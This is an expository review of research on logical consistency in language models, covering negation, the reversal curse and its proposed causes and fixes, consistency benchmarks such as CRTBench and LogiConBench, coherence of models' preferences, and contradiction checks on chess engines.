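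*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that, in a 2023 study, larger models were no better at detecting negation than smaller ones, and sometimes worse, unless they had also been trained to follow instructions. Even with this training, recent models often fail on negated questions. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found that they gave the same answer as before to 37% to 71% of questions after negation was added, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?"

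## Why a fact learned in one direction can fail in the other

Restating a fact in the opposite order should be easier than negating it, because the claim stays the same. If Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space, then the first woman to travel to space was Valentina Tereshkova. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that language models trained on such a sentence in one order often could not answer a question that required the reverse order.

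### Facts about invented people

Berglund and colleagues first used facts about invented people, so that the facts could not already be in any model's training data. GPT-4 generated names and descriptions, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and the researchers sorted them into three groups of 30 facts. The first group always put the name before the description, and the second always put the description first. The third gave each fact in both orders, in separate documents, so that the models could learn that such sentences are reversible. Each fact came in 30 wordings. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on all three groups, then tested it on the first two, using new wordings. The table shows the accuracy of the largest model.

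| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% partly reflects strict scoring, since the model had to reproduce a whole description exactly.

A model could have learned something about the reverse order without ranking the right name first, so Berglund and colleagues also compared the probabilities of the correct name and a random name from the same set. Given a description, GPT-3 did not assign the correct name a higher probability. In 11 of 12 training runs the correct name was slightly less probable, although none of the differences was statistically significant.

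The failure was as complete in a GPT-3 model with 175 billion weights as in one with 350 million. This is evidence against the view that violations shrink as models grow, at least within the GPT-3 family. Enlarging the dataset to 40,000 documents didn't help the smaller model.

### Celebrities and their parents

The second test used real facts. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities, and it named 79% of them, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they then asked it to name a child of each parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts at each question. For example, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son.

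This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows which sentences GPT-4 trained on, and its developers may have tuned it to withhold information about private individuals. That tuning cannot be the whole explanation, because Llama-1 models without it were also much better at naming parents than children.

A more serious objection is that the reverse question is rarer and harder. People seldom write about Mary Lee Pfeiffer without having already mentioned her son. The experiment with invented people controlled for difficulty. Both of its groups included questions that gave a description and asked for a name, and GPT-3 got 96.7% of these right when the description had come first in training and none when the name had come first. Rarity is part of the explanation, because if a model has to learn each order from its own examples, it will fail on the orders that people rarely write.

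Fine-tuning on a few dozen facts also differs from ordinary training. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) instead used biographies of 100,000 invented people in pretraining. Every biography began with the person's name. When given six details about a person, such as a birth date, and asked for the full name, the standard model was right 0.0% of the time.

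People, too, find it harder to recite the alphabet backwards than forwards, but Berglund and colleagues know of no ordering effect in humans as severe as a complete failure to reverse a learned fact.

### Which facts can be reversed

The phrase "A is B" covers several relations. "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne" states an identity, and identity is symmetric, so if x = y, then y = x. "A poodle is a dog" places one class within another, and its reverse, "a dog is a poodle", is false. "Parent of" is also not symmetric, but it has an inverse, "child of".

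Critics are therefore right that many relations cannot simply be reversed. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by defining the task more carefully. Under this definition, a model that has learned "A has relation R to B" should be able to find A when given B and the inverse of R. The tests on invented people and on parents both fit this definition.

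A failed reversal is not always a contradiction. A model that says it doesn't know who composed "Abyssal Melodies" has failed to draw a conclusion, but it hasn't contradicted itself. If it names someone other than Hawthorne, it contradicts the fact it gives in the other direction, because the description fits only one person. When a model is asked to name a mother's child, a different answer may also be correct, since she may have several children. Berglund and colleagues asked each of these questions ten times, partly to allow for siblings.

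The same models can reverse a fact stated in the prompt. When the prompt contained the statement and three worked examples, GPT-3 models of four sizes reversed between 97% and 100% of the facts. Attention can link the description in the question to the same description in the statement, and the model can then copy the name beside it. This procedure works for every fact. Without the statement in the prompt, the model's weights must already provide a link from that particular description to that particular name.

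### How training strengthens one direction

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, explain why that link may never form. In their simplified transformer, the knowledge amounts to a table of scores with a row for each input token and a column for each possible output. The scores in row A determine which token the model predicts after reading A and a relation such as "is the parent of". Training on "A is the parent of B" then works as follows:

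1. At the start, every score is 0, so each of the M tokens in the vocabulary has a probability of 1/M.
2. The model reads A and predicts the last token, for which the correct answer is B. Training changes each score in row A in proportion to the target (1 for B, 0 for every other token) minus the current probability.
3. The score for B therefore rises and the others in row A fall, until B has a probability close to 1.
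4. The question "B is the child of whom?" uses row B. That row took no part in the prediction, so its scores are still 0 and A still has a probability of 1/M.

When the text continues after B, the model also takes B as input, but only to predict the words that follow, so the loss still has no term for predicting A from B.

Zhu and colleagues prove that in this model the probability of the trained direction approaches 1, while that of the reverse never exceeds 1/M. They then trained a 24-layer transformer on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 pairs in only one. On the missing direction of the 60 pairs, the network never did better than guessing, and the scores from B to A stayed near zero, so the 140 two-way pairs had not taught it a general rule for reversing pairs.

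Zhu and colleagues warn that training with a loss that treats both directions alike might teach a model to turn "John is tall" into "tall is John".

### When one thing has two representations

The table does not connect A as an input with A as an output. A network that used the same representation for both might do better. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, tested this by giving every person and relation a single learned vector in place of a written name. They trained standard left-to-right transformers on many facts in both orders and on facts about other people in one order only.

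These networks did learn to reverse. Their mean reciprocal rank on the missing facts, which is 1 if the correct answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second, was between 0.81 and 0.98. So a left-to-right objective does not rule out reversal, and the negative theorem depends on its simplifying assumptions. Wang and Sun also used thousands of entities, far more than Zhu and colleagues' 200 pairs, and trained for up to 3 million steps. When they replaced the vectors with two-word names, accuracy fell to 0.0%.

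Wang and Sun suggest two reasons why written names make facts hard to reverse. The first, inconsistency, is that a network represents a person it reads about in its lower layers and a person it is about to name in its upper layers, and nothing forces the two representations to match. The second, entanglement, is that names such as Tom Smith and Tom Jones activate some of the same units, so an update meant for one person's representation also shifts the other's. In their analysis, this shift is proportional to how much the two activity patterns overlap.

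To reduce inconsistency, researchers trained the network to predict a representation of the next person instead of the words of the name. The network could then reverse many facts, but performance fell as it became deeper or more people shared a name. Adding a memory layer that keeps different names apart greatly improved the results. The memory layer alone did not help a standard transformer, which suggests that inconsistency is the main obstacle.

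These results indirectly support the view that the failure comes from the representations the architecture tends to learn. The experiments show that matching representations are enough for reversal to work, but not that commercial models fail because they lack such representations. The remedy also requires an engineer to know where in the network each person's representation will appear.

### Changing the training text

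If models fail because they never learned the link in the reverse direction, training on reversed text should supply it. Golovneva and colleagues trained models on each passage both as written and backwards. For example, a sentence saying that Tom Cruise was born to Mary Lee Pfeiffer also appeared with her name at the start and his at the end. They did not change the architecture or the training objective. The table shows how well a model with 7 billion weights answered questions about invented people when each question used the order missing from the original text.

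| Fine-tuning text | Find the name | Find the description |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Original and reversed, names kept whole | 89.7% | 6.0% |
| Original and reversed in random chunks of up to 25 tokens | 99.0% | 70.0% |

The answer had to stay in one piece. Reversing every word or token separately gained only 2 to 3 points, because the model then learned names and descriptions backwards. This may partly explain why Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) conclude in *The Factorization Curse* that reversing tokens does not solve the problem.

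In a reversed biography, the person's name comes after the six other details. Models trained on these biographies could recover nearly every full name from all six, but almost none from the birth date alone. This also fits the proposed mechanism, because the models had learned to predict the name from the combination of details that preceded it in training.

The method had a smaller effect on real knowledge. After pretraining with mostly word-by-word reversal, a model with 1.4 billion weights named the celebrity child of a given parent within ten attempts in 10.4% of cases. A standard model trained with the same amount of computation did so in 3.9% of cases, but its average score on ordinary benchmarks was slightly higher (49.4 against 47.6).

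A left-to-right model can answer in both directions if its training data includes reversed text, so that each fact appears in both orders. This supports blaming the data for the failure, but only in a limited sense, because a model given both orders does not have to learn that one implies the other.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, improved a model's reversals without training it on the answers. They added training sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which contain no information about who is married to whom. With the usual objective and architecture, a model with 1 billion weights went from reversing almost no facts correctly to reversing as many as 50%.

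Their proof relies on gradient descent's tendency to find simple solutions. In a reduced version with one couple, the model has a table of four scores: A to A, A to B, B to A and B to B. Suppose training drives the scores towards the table with the lowest nuclear norm, a measure that tends to be lower when the rows are multiples of each other.

| Scores that training fixes at 1 | Norm if B to A is 0 | Norm if B to A is 1 |
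|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | 2 |
| A to B, A to A, B to B | 2.24 | 2 |

The simplest table has no reverse link with only the forward fact, but it includes one once the identity sentences are added. The proof also assumes that the model already represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband", which real models do only roughly. Even so, a success rate of 50% is strong evidence against the claim that left-to-right models can reverse a fact only after seeing it in reverse.

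### Predicting in any order

A masked language model such as BERT learns to fill in words hidden anywhere in a sentence. When trained on "A is B", it sometimes has to predict A from B, which left-to-right prediction does not require. BERT's high scores on symmetric and inverse relations in Kassner and colleagues' artificial texts fit this account. So does an early comparison in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023). In the test on invented people, GLM, which was trained to fill in blanks, got about 80% of the names right and Llama got none, though the two models also differ in other ways.

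Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) isolated the cause in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. They compared masked models with a left-to-right model (Gemma-3 4B on the last two datasets) that read a sentence with a gap before predicting the complete sentence. They then repeated the training without ever hiding the entity that answers the reverse question.

| Facts | Masked model | Left-to-right model with gaps | Either model, answer never hidden |
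|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Reading in both directions was therefore not enough. The models had to practise predicting A from B, which supports blaming the objective.

Even when the models succeeded, they seem to have stored the two directions as separate entries, although a more complicated link between them remains possible. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that the models' internal activity for a fact was far from that for its reverse. They also looked for a consistent shift from any fact to its reverse, but a simple classifier could not reliably tell such shifts from the differences between other facts.

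Jeon and colleagues argue that the objective is only part of the explanation. Hiding A in "A is B" teaches a model to find A when B is on its right, whereas the reverse question puts B on the left. In their one-layer model, B's contribution to the score for A is a product:

contribution = attention paid to B × strength of the link from B to A.

When position affects attention but not the learned link between A and B, training with B on the right also helps when B is on the left. Researchers tested this by training one-layer models on pairs in a single order and varying only how the models represent position. On sequences of ten tokens, all the masked models scored at least 98% in the trained order. In the reverse order, they scored 11.5% when position also altered the link, 43.1% with rotary encoding (the usual method in current language models), and 99.8% with a method that only adjusts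 attention by distance. A left-to-right model scored 0.0%. The training objective creates the link, and the architecture determines how well the model can use it in a new position.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

Masked diffusion models apply this kind of training to text generation. They start with a row of hidden tokens and fill them in over several steps, in any order. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) introduces one called LLaDA and tests it, without fine-tuning, on 496 pairs of lines from famous Chinese poems. GPT-4o gave the next line 82.7% of the time but the previous line only 34.3%. LLaDA scored 48.8% and 42.4%, so it was less accurate on next lines, but its accuracy depended much less on direction.

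Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned recent models on facts in one direction and tested the models in both directions. The first two models in the table are diffusion models, and the others predict from left to right. T-REx is a collection of general facts.

| Model | Parent to child, as trained | Reversed | T-REx, as trained | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | 76.7% | 48.3% | 92.3% | 81.5% |
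| Dream 7B | 62.0% | 50.0% | 83.0% | 35.0% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 89.9% | 0.5% | 89.8% | 2.3% |
| Qwen-3.5 4B | 99.0% | 3.0% | 100% | 0.0% |

Qwen-3.5 was the best of the four models at learning the facts but among the worst at reversing them, so at least some left-to-right models of 2026 still show the reversal curse. But the test was harsh. Training repeated the same one-way facts 150 times, which may have discouraged answers in the other direction. Jeon and colleagues also limited replies to 32 tokens, which left Qwen-3.5, a reasoning model, little room to reason. They argue that written reasoning would not by itself guarantee that a model could retrieve the fact.

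Diffusion models are not immune either. He, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DiffER*, trained LLaDA on statements of the form "A's parent is B" and taught it to answer one question about them:

| Question | Answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Who is A's parent? (as trained) | B | 92.00% |
| Whose child is A? | B | 24.45% |
| Who is B's child? | A | 46.73% |
| Whose parent is B? | A | 24.92% |

The first and second questions have the same answer, but LLaDA did no better on the second than on the reversed questions. Part of the apparent reversal failure in this test is therefore sensitivity to wording, which only a control question like the second can reveal.

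None of these results shows how often the strongest commercial models of 2026 fail on real facts. Their training text may contain a well-known fact in both orders, and a model with web search can look up Mary Lee Pfeiffer and find her son's name. Failures should be most common when a model has to answer from memory about a fact that people rarely write down, and almost always write in the same order.

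## Whether scale and step-by-step reasoning restore consistency

Richardson and colleagues measured the probabilities of single words and found that larger pretrained models scored lower than smaller ones on implication and transitivity. But most people use models that developers have tuned to answer questions, some of which are also trained to reason in writing first. If violations are ordinary errors, these models should give contradictory answers less often when they are larger or reason first.

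### Five versions of one question

*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, by Alexander Gu and Alan Chen, introduces CRTBench, a set of 350 question families, each with a base question and four reformulations. The table shows a paraphrase of one family, about rain and wet ground.

| Version | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Whenever it rains, the ground gets wet. It is raining. Is the ground wet? | Yes |
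| Contrapositive | Whenever the ground isn't wet, there is no rain. It is raining now. Is the ground wet? | Yes |
| Double negation | Is it not true that the ground isn't wet? | Yes |
| Negation flip | Is it true that the ground isn't wet? | No |
| Passive voice | Has the ground been made wet? | Yes |

"If P then Q" and its contrapositive, "if not Q then not P", always have the same truth value. The passive version is a control rewording. Models could answer "yes", "no" or "cannot be determined".

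A family counts as consistent only if all five answers are right, so the score mixes inconsistency with plain error. But if the base answer is right and another answer is wrong, the two conflict, provided the versions really are equivalent or opposite. The base accuracy minus the share of families with five right answers is therefore the minimum share of families that contain a conflict. The third column of the next table shows how often all five answers would be right if each had the base error rate and the errors were independent.

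| Model | Base accuracy | Five right, if errors were independent | Five right, actual | Families with a conflict, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 94.6% | 60.3% | 38.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0% | 81.5% | 85.4% | 10.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 94.6% | 86.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9% | 69.2% | 86.6% | 6.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 77.8% | 86.9% | 8.2% |
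| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 85.4% | 89.4% | 7.5% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 93.2% | 96.9% | 1.7% |

Only the two GPT-5.4 models without reasoning did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. The other models did better, which means their wrong answers tended to fall in the same families.

The reformulations were much harder for GPT-5.4-mini than the base questions, and two forms caused most of the inconsistencies. Its answer to the contrapositive disagreed with its base answer in about 80 families, and its answer to the double negation disagreed in about 54. The other forms together produced about 29 disagreements, only 4 of them from the passive voice, so sensitivity to wording in general cannot explain the pattern.

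The contrapositive version also requires a longer deduction. In the base question, the wet ground follows directly from the rule and the rain. In the contrapositive version, the model has to suppose that the ground is dry, infer that it isn't raining, notice that this contradicts the second sentence, and reject the supposition. On the ordinary-error view, harder questions should produce more errors, but these errors also show that accuracy on the base questions is a poor guide to accuracy on equivalent ones.

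Scale helped here. GPT-5.4 and its smaller version had the same base accuracy, but GPT-5.4 got all five answers right in 86.6% of families, compared with 60.3% for the smaller model. Its agreement on contrapositives was also higher, at 93.8% compared with 72.4%. GPT-5.4 failed half of the nested negation families, which accounted for more than half of its failures. Questions in these families apply as many as three negations to a simple fact, such as "cats are mammals".

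Some of the failures on negation may come from ambiguous English. "Is it not the case that the ground is dry?" can ask whether a negated statement is true or suggest that the ground is dry, and the two readings call for opposite answers. Gu and Chen checked the questions but did not test them on other people, so nobody knows how many careful readers would miss the intended reading. Also, one printed pair, which asks whether an animal is necessarily a dog and whether we can rule out that it is a dog, is not a true reversal. Answering "no" to the first and "yes" to the second would be a mistake in context, but not a contradiction.

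### What reasoning repaired and what it disrupted

GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini have a setting that controls how much they reason before answering. Raising it from none to high increased GPT-5.4-mini's score from 60.3% to 85.4%. GPT-5.4 scored 86.6% at both settings and failed 47 families each time, but mostly different ones.

| Category (50 families each) | GPT-5.4, no reasoning | GPT-5.4, high reasoning |
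|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | 86% | 100% |
| Syllogisms | 94% | 94% |
| De Morgan's laws | 100% | 100% |
| Quantifiers ("all", "some") | 92% | 20% |
| Several-step inference | 100% | 100% |
| Nested negation | 50% | 94% |
| Conditional fallacies | 84% | 98% |

Excluding the quantifier families, reasoning raised the score from 85.7% to 97.7%. On the 250 quantifier questions, GPT-5.4 answered "cannot be determined" 5 times without reasoning and 119 times with it. All of these replies count as wrong under the answer key. With reasoning on, they were the model's only errors on these questions, so it never answered "yes" where the key has "no", or the reverse.

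The answer key could be wrong. In modern logic, "all A are B" does not imply "some A are B", because there may be no A at all. If there are no unicorns, "all unicorns have horns" is true but "some unicorns have horns" is false. Traditional logic assumes that some A exist, as Dong and colleagues do in their test of syllogisms. If the quantifier questions rely on that assumption, "cannot be determined" is a defensible answer, and a model that reasons longer is more likely to reach it. Gu and Chen print no question from this category, so this explanation remains unconfirmed.

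A faulty answer key would not explain all of the model's inconsistency, because equivalent questions should get the same answer, whatever that answer is. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 replied "cannot be determined" to 24 of the 50 base questions and 38 of the 50 double negations, so it must have answered the two versions differently in at least 14 families.

Gu and Chen define the published figure for each form as the share of families in which both the base answer and the reformulated answer were right. GPT-5.4 with reasoning could not have scored 95.4% on double negation under that definition, because it answered only 92.9% of the base questions correctly. The figure makes sense if it measures how often the two answers agreed, which is closer to consistency in the strict sense.

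Instructing models to think step by step had much less effect than using a model's built-in reasoning. In Gu and Chen's tests, the instruction raised GPT-5.4-mini's score by only 1.4 points and did not change GPT-5.4's. The best result came from o4-mini, an older OpenAI model that always reasons before answering.

### Tests with less favourable results

*Logical Consistency Under Pressure* tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and the reasoning model o3, on 493 sets of related questions. The best model, GPT-4.1, does not have built-in reasoning. It answered 83.0% of the questions correctly but was consistent on only 46.7% of the sets. Across the models, the gap between the two measures ranged from 36 to 57 percentage points.

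Independent errors alone would produce much of this gap. The sets contain 3.9 questions on average, so if a set counts only when every answer is right, independent errors at a rate of 17% would leave about 49% of sets without an error, which is close to GPT-4.1's result. Its score is therefore little evidence of a special difficulty with logical relations, unlike GPT-5.4-mini's result on CRTBench. Still, newer reasoning models surprisingly did no better, which is evidence against the idea that reasoning reliably restores consistency.

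Training data may matter more than size for consistency. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (2026) used multiple-choice questions in which every option is acceptable and tested whether a model's later answers contradicted its choice. Larger size alone did not improve consistency, but further training on code and mathematics did. However, models with that training also made more logical errors of other kinds.

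### Deciding which statements can be true together

*LogiConBench* (2026) tests a related ability by giving a model two to five statements and asking which combinations of true and false are possible. For "p" and "p or q", three of the four combinations are possible, because "p" can't be true while "p or q" is false. A model that can't do this task will struggle to notice its own contradictions, though a model that does it well could still contradict itself across separate conversations.

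Older tests have become too easy for strong models. GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast both score above 95% on several of them, including BeliefBank, the set of facts about animals and plants on which Macaw did badly. On the new test, GPT-5 judged single combinations correctly about 90% of the time. When it had to list every possible combination, its exact score averaged only 34%, even with worked examples in the prompt.

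Most of that drop comes from the number of decisions. Five statements have 32 combinations, and one mistake makes the whole list wrong. The next table shows how often GPT-5's lists would be right if it judged each combination independently, at the accuracy measured without worked examples.

| Statements | Combinations | Accuracy on one combination | Whole list right, if independent | Whole list right, actual |
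|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 90.1% | 66% | 38.3% |
| 3 | 8 | 89.9% | 43% | 43.9% |
| 4 | 16 | 90.1% | 19% | 25.0% |
| 5 | 32 | 87.5% | 1% | 7.3% |

With three or more statements, GPT-5 did at least as well as independence predicts. Only the result for two statements is unexpectedly low.

The answer key may also contain errors. To find the possible combinations, the researchers connect the statements through a chain of simpler ones and exclude any combination that breaks a link. This can miss contradictions. For example, "p and q" and "p and not q" each imply p. Treating all three statements as true breaks neither link, but "p and q" and "p and not q" cannot both be true. As described, the method would accept this impossible combination.

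A model that reasons correctly would then reject some combinations that the key marks as possible, probably more often as the number of statements grows. GPT-5's results fit this pattern. With two statements, it agreed with the key on 88.4% of the combinations marked possible and 91.7% of those marked impossible. With five, the figures were 78.4% and 96.6%. The researchers attribute the difference to a bias in the model, which is plausible, and both causes may contribute.

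The worked example in the version submitted for review has a plainer mistake. It allows "p or not u" to be false while "p" is true, which is impossible because "p" alone makes the statement true. The same version reports accuracies of up to 109% on its harder questions. Most of the labels are probably right, since GPT-5 agreed with the answer key 90% of the time, but the errors make the test a poor guide to how far the strongest models fall short.

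### Judgements that conflict with a model's other answers

The medical benchmark in *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* compares a model's judgement with the judgement that its own answers imply. It uses RoB 2.0, a procedure for deciding whether flaws in a clinical trial could have distorted its results. The procedure has three levels:

1. The assessor answers 22 specific questions about the trial, such as whether patients knew which treatment they received.
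2. A decision map converts the answers into a risk rating of low, some concerns or high for each of five domains.
3. The overall rating is normally the worst of the five.

The researchers asked ten models all the questions for 626 assessments of 201 trials, and also asked them for the ratings directly. They then applied the decision map to each model's answers and checked whether the result matched the model's direct rating.

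| Model | Domain ratings that match the model's answers | Assessments in which all five match |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.6% | 46.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.9% | 38.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0% | 37.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.2% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 78.7% | 28.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.1% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 51.4% | 3.0% |

Even the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave at least one rating that conflicted with its own answers in more than half of the assessments. Most of these conflicts were in one domain, departures from the intended treatment, where its ratings matched its answers 58% of the time, compared with at least 88% in each of the others. Multiplying its five match rates gives 47%, almost exactly the share of assessments in which all five ratings matched, so there is no sign that a conflict in one domain made conflicts in the others more likely.

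In the final step, the models' overall ratings followed the worst-domain rule, a simple rule applied to five ratings, in 94% to 100% of assessments. But the models often failed to reproduce the more complicated map from answers to ratings.

How serious these conflicts are depends on whether the decision map was in the prompt. If it was, a mismatch means the model failed to apply a stated rule, but if the model had to recall the map, it may have misremembered it. The map is also a convention, and in RoB 2.0 it only proposes a rating for each domain. A human assessor could have good reasons to depart from it, but the benchmark counts every departure as a violation.

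Replacing the direct ratings with ratings derived from the models' own answers improved accuracy by 2% to 24%, which is some evidence that the direct ratings were usually the less accurate of the two. The models' detailed answers evidently contained information that the models didn't use when they gave direct ratings, much as Macaw often didn't use related facts unless they were in the question.

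### Whether preferences become coherent

Preferences can be inconsistent even though they have no correct answers. Someone who prefers x to y, y to z and z to x has a preference cycle, and no ranking can represent all three.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. The models had to reply "A" or "B". In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle (preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X), compared with the 25% that coin tosses would produce. The researchers measured capability by a model's score on a general knowledge test, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of size.

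The researchers also fitted a utility to each outcome, which is a number for how much the model values it. Each utility has an average μ and a variance σ² to allow for unstable choices. The predicted chance of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If x has an average utility of 1 and y has 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues fitted these numbers to some of a model's choices and used them to predict others. The predictions were more accurate for more capable models, which they take as evidence that coherent values emerge with scale.

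The basic finding holds for newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.5, and predicted 94.4% of their held-out choices on average. Size no longer made much difference, since the fairly small Qwen3.5-9B reached 93.6%.

One objection is that forced-choice questions make a model express preferences it would not otherwise express. Mazeika and colleagues inferred from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found a similar pattern when the choice was forced, but GPT-4o consistently valued lives in different countries equally when it could give a neutral answer. The forced choices may therefore be coherent with one another and still misrepresent how the model would answer a freer question. Mazeika and colleagues'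 procedure can also hide one kind of inconsistency, because it presents each pair in both orders and combines the results. A model that always picked the first option would appear indifferent rather than inconsistent.

*Incoherent Values?* tests finer distinctions, using seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, ordered from least to most desirable. In an invented example, the versions might range from a river becoming slightly cleaner to the river becoming safe to drink from. The paper compares every version with 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each. A model is inconsistent if it prefers the more desirable of two versions but chooses that version less often than the other when each is compared with the same unrelated outcome.

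| Model | No reasoning | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The figures are the share of comparisons in which the win rate never fell from one version to the next. GPT-5.4 picked the better of two versions 99% of the time when it saw them side by side, so it understood the order. Without reasoning, it still broke that order in more than half of the comparisons with outside outcomes. The best GPT-5.4 model was the middle-sized one, with or without reasoning.

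The test is strict, because one small dip among seven win rates is enough to fail. The dips were often slight, and a smooth rising curve usually fitted the results well. A model can also pass without responding to the differences between the seven versions. If it always chose the outside outcome, for example, its win rate would be 0 for every version. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score but also unusually flat win rates, and reasoning made a detectable upward trend 9 to 12 points less common in all three GPT-5.4 models. Part of the apparent gain from reasoning may therefore come from choices that depend less on the versions, just as a classifier can reduce its violations by rarely predicting a contradiction.

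These results conflict less than they appear to. Most pairs drawn from 500 varied outcomes are far apart in value, so a rough ranking is enough to avoid nearly all cycles, but comparing neighbouring versions of one outcome requires a much finer ranking. Models may also be less consistent in the choices they make while carrying out tasks. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites a study by Yamin and colleagues that found only moderate coherence in the preferences that models reveal through their behaviour.

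### What machine-checked proofs add

There appear to be no published results from tests of this kind on models released since mid-2026. More recent evidence of AI systems' logical abilities comes from mathematics. The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026) that OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. Lance Fortnow describes the refutation and its machine-checked proof in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026).

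The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the consistency problem of deciding whether many conditions can all be true together. Each condition has the form "at least one of these three statements holds", where any of the statements may be negated. According to the hypothesis, every method needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables in the worst case. The proof shows that a faster method exists.

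The proof is written in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step. The program accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps by fixed rules, and it rejects the whole proof if any step fails. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but they don't have to trust the AI's reasoning.

An AI system produced a long proof that solved a major open problem. Such a proof needs a great many steps that fit together, so this is strong evidence against the claim that systems trained on data cannot reach exact logical reasoning. It is much weaker evidence of how often a model contradicts itself, for three reasons.

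The checker filters the output. If a model has a 1% chance of writing a valid proof on each attempt, it has a more than 99% chance of writing at least one in 500 attempts, and the checker will pick out a valid one. A person who asks the same model a single question sees one unfiltered attempt. The checker resembles the constrained output that removed every violation from the driving detector, except that it rejects invalid work instead of correcting it.

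A proof also keeps all its steps in one place, and each step refers to earlier ones, so the checker can compare them. A program can compare two answers from separate conversations only after someone has linked the questions and translated both answers into a form it can check.

Finally, one valid proof shows that a model can reason correctly, but consistency has to hold across every set of related questions. A mathematician can prove a difficult theorem and still give conflicting answers to two awkwardly worded questions. The proofs are therefore compatible with a high violation rate in ordinary use. They also suggest a way to lower that rate where people can state the rules formally, because a model can use a checker's error reports to keep revising until no errors remain.

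## Whether inconsistency shows that an answer is wrong

If two answers cannot both be true, at least one is wrong, even if nobody knows the correct answer. This helps with questions that have no answer key and that no program can check the way it can check a formal proof. For example, nobody can look up the winner of a future election, and no human can grade the moves of a chess engine that plays better than any human. In such cases, a contradiction may be the only visible sign of an error.

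The same reasoning works for probabilities. Forecasts of 60% for an event and 50% for its opposite add up to 110%, so at least one is wrong whether or not the event happens. The outcome alone could not show this, because a 60% forecast can be right even if the event doesn't happen.

### Chess, forecasts and bail

Fluri and colleagues looked for contradictions in three areas where they could not check individual answers. In chess, besides rotating the board, they played the move that the engine Leela Chess Zero recommended and compared its estimates of the winning chances before and after. The two should be close, because the first estimate already accounts for good play. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning. After its recommended move, which allowed White to force checkmate, the estimate fell to 0%. The estimate changed by more than a quarter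 of the engine's scale in only 0.03% of 400,000 positions. Letting the engine search eight times as far reduced failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

Search depth also matters for Stockfish, another engine. In earlier tests, it often gave equivalent positions different scores. Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, repeated those tests with deeper searches and positions from real games. They found Stockfish much more consistent and concluded that such tests are "not yet an effective technique" for finding its faults. A contradiction between two shallow estimates still shows that one of them is wrong, but a deeper search may be enough to correct it.

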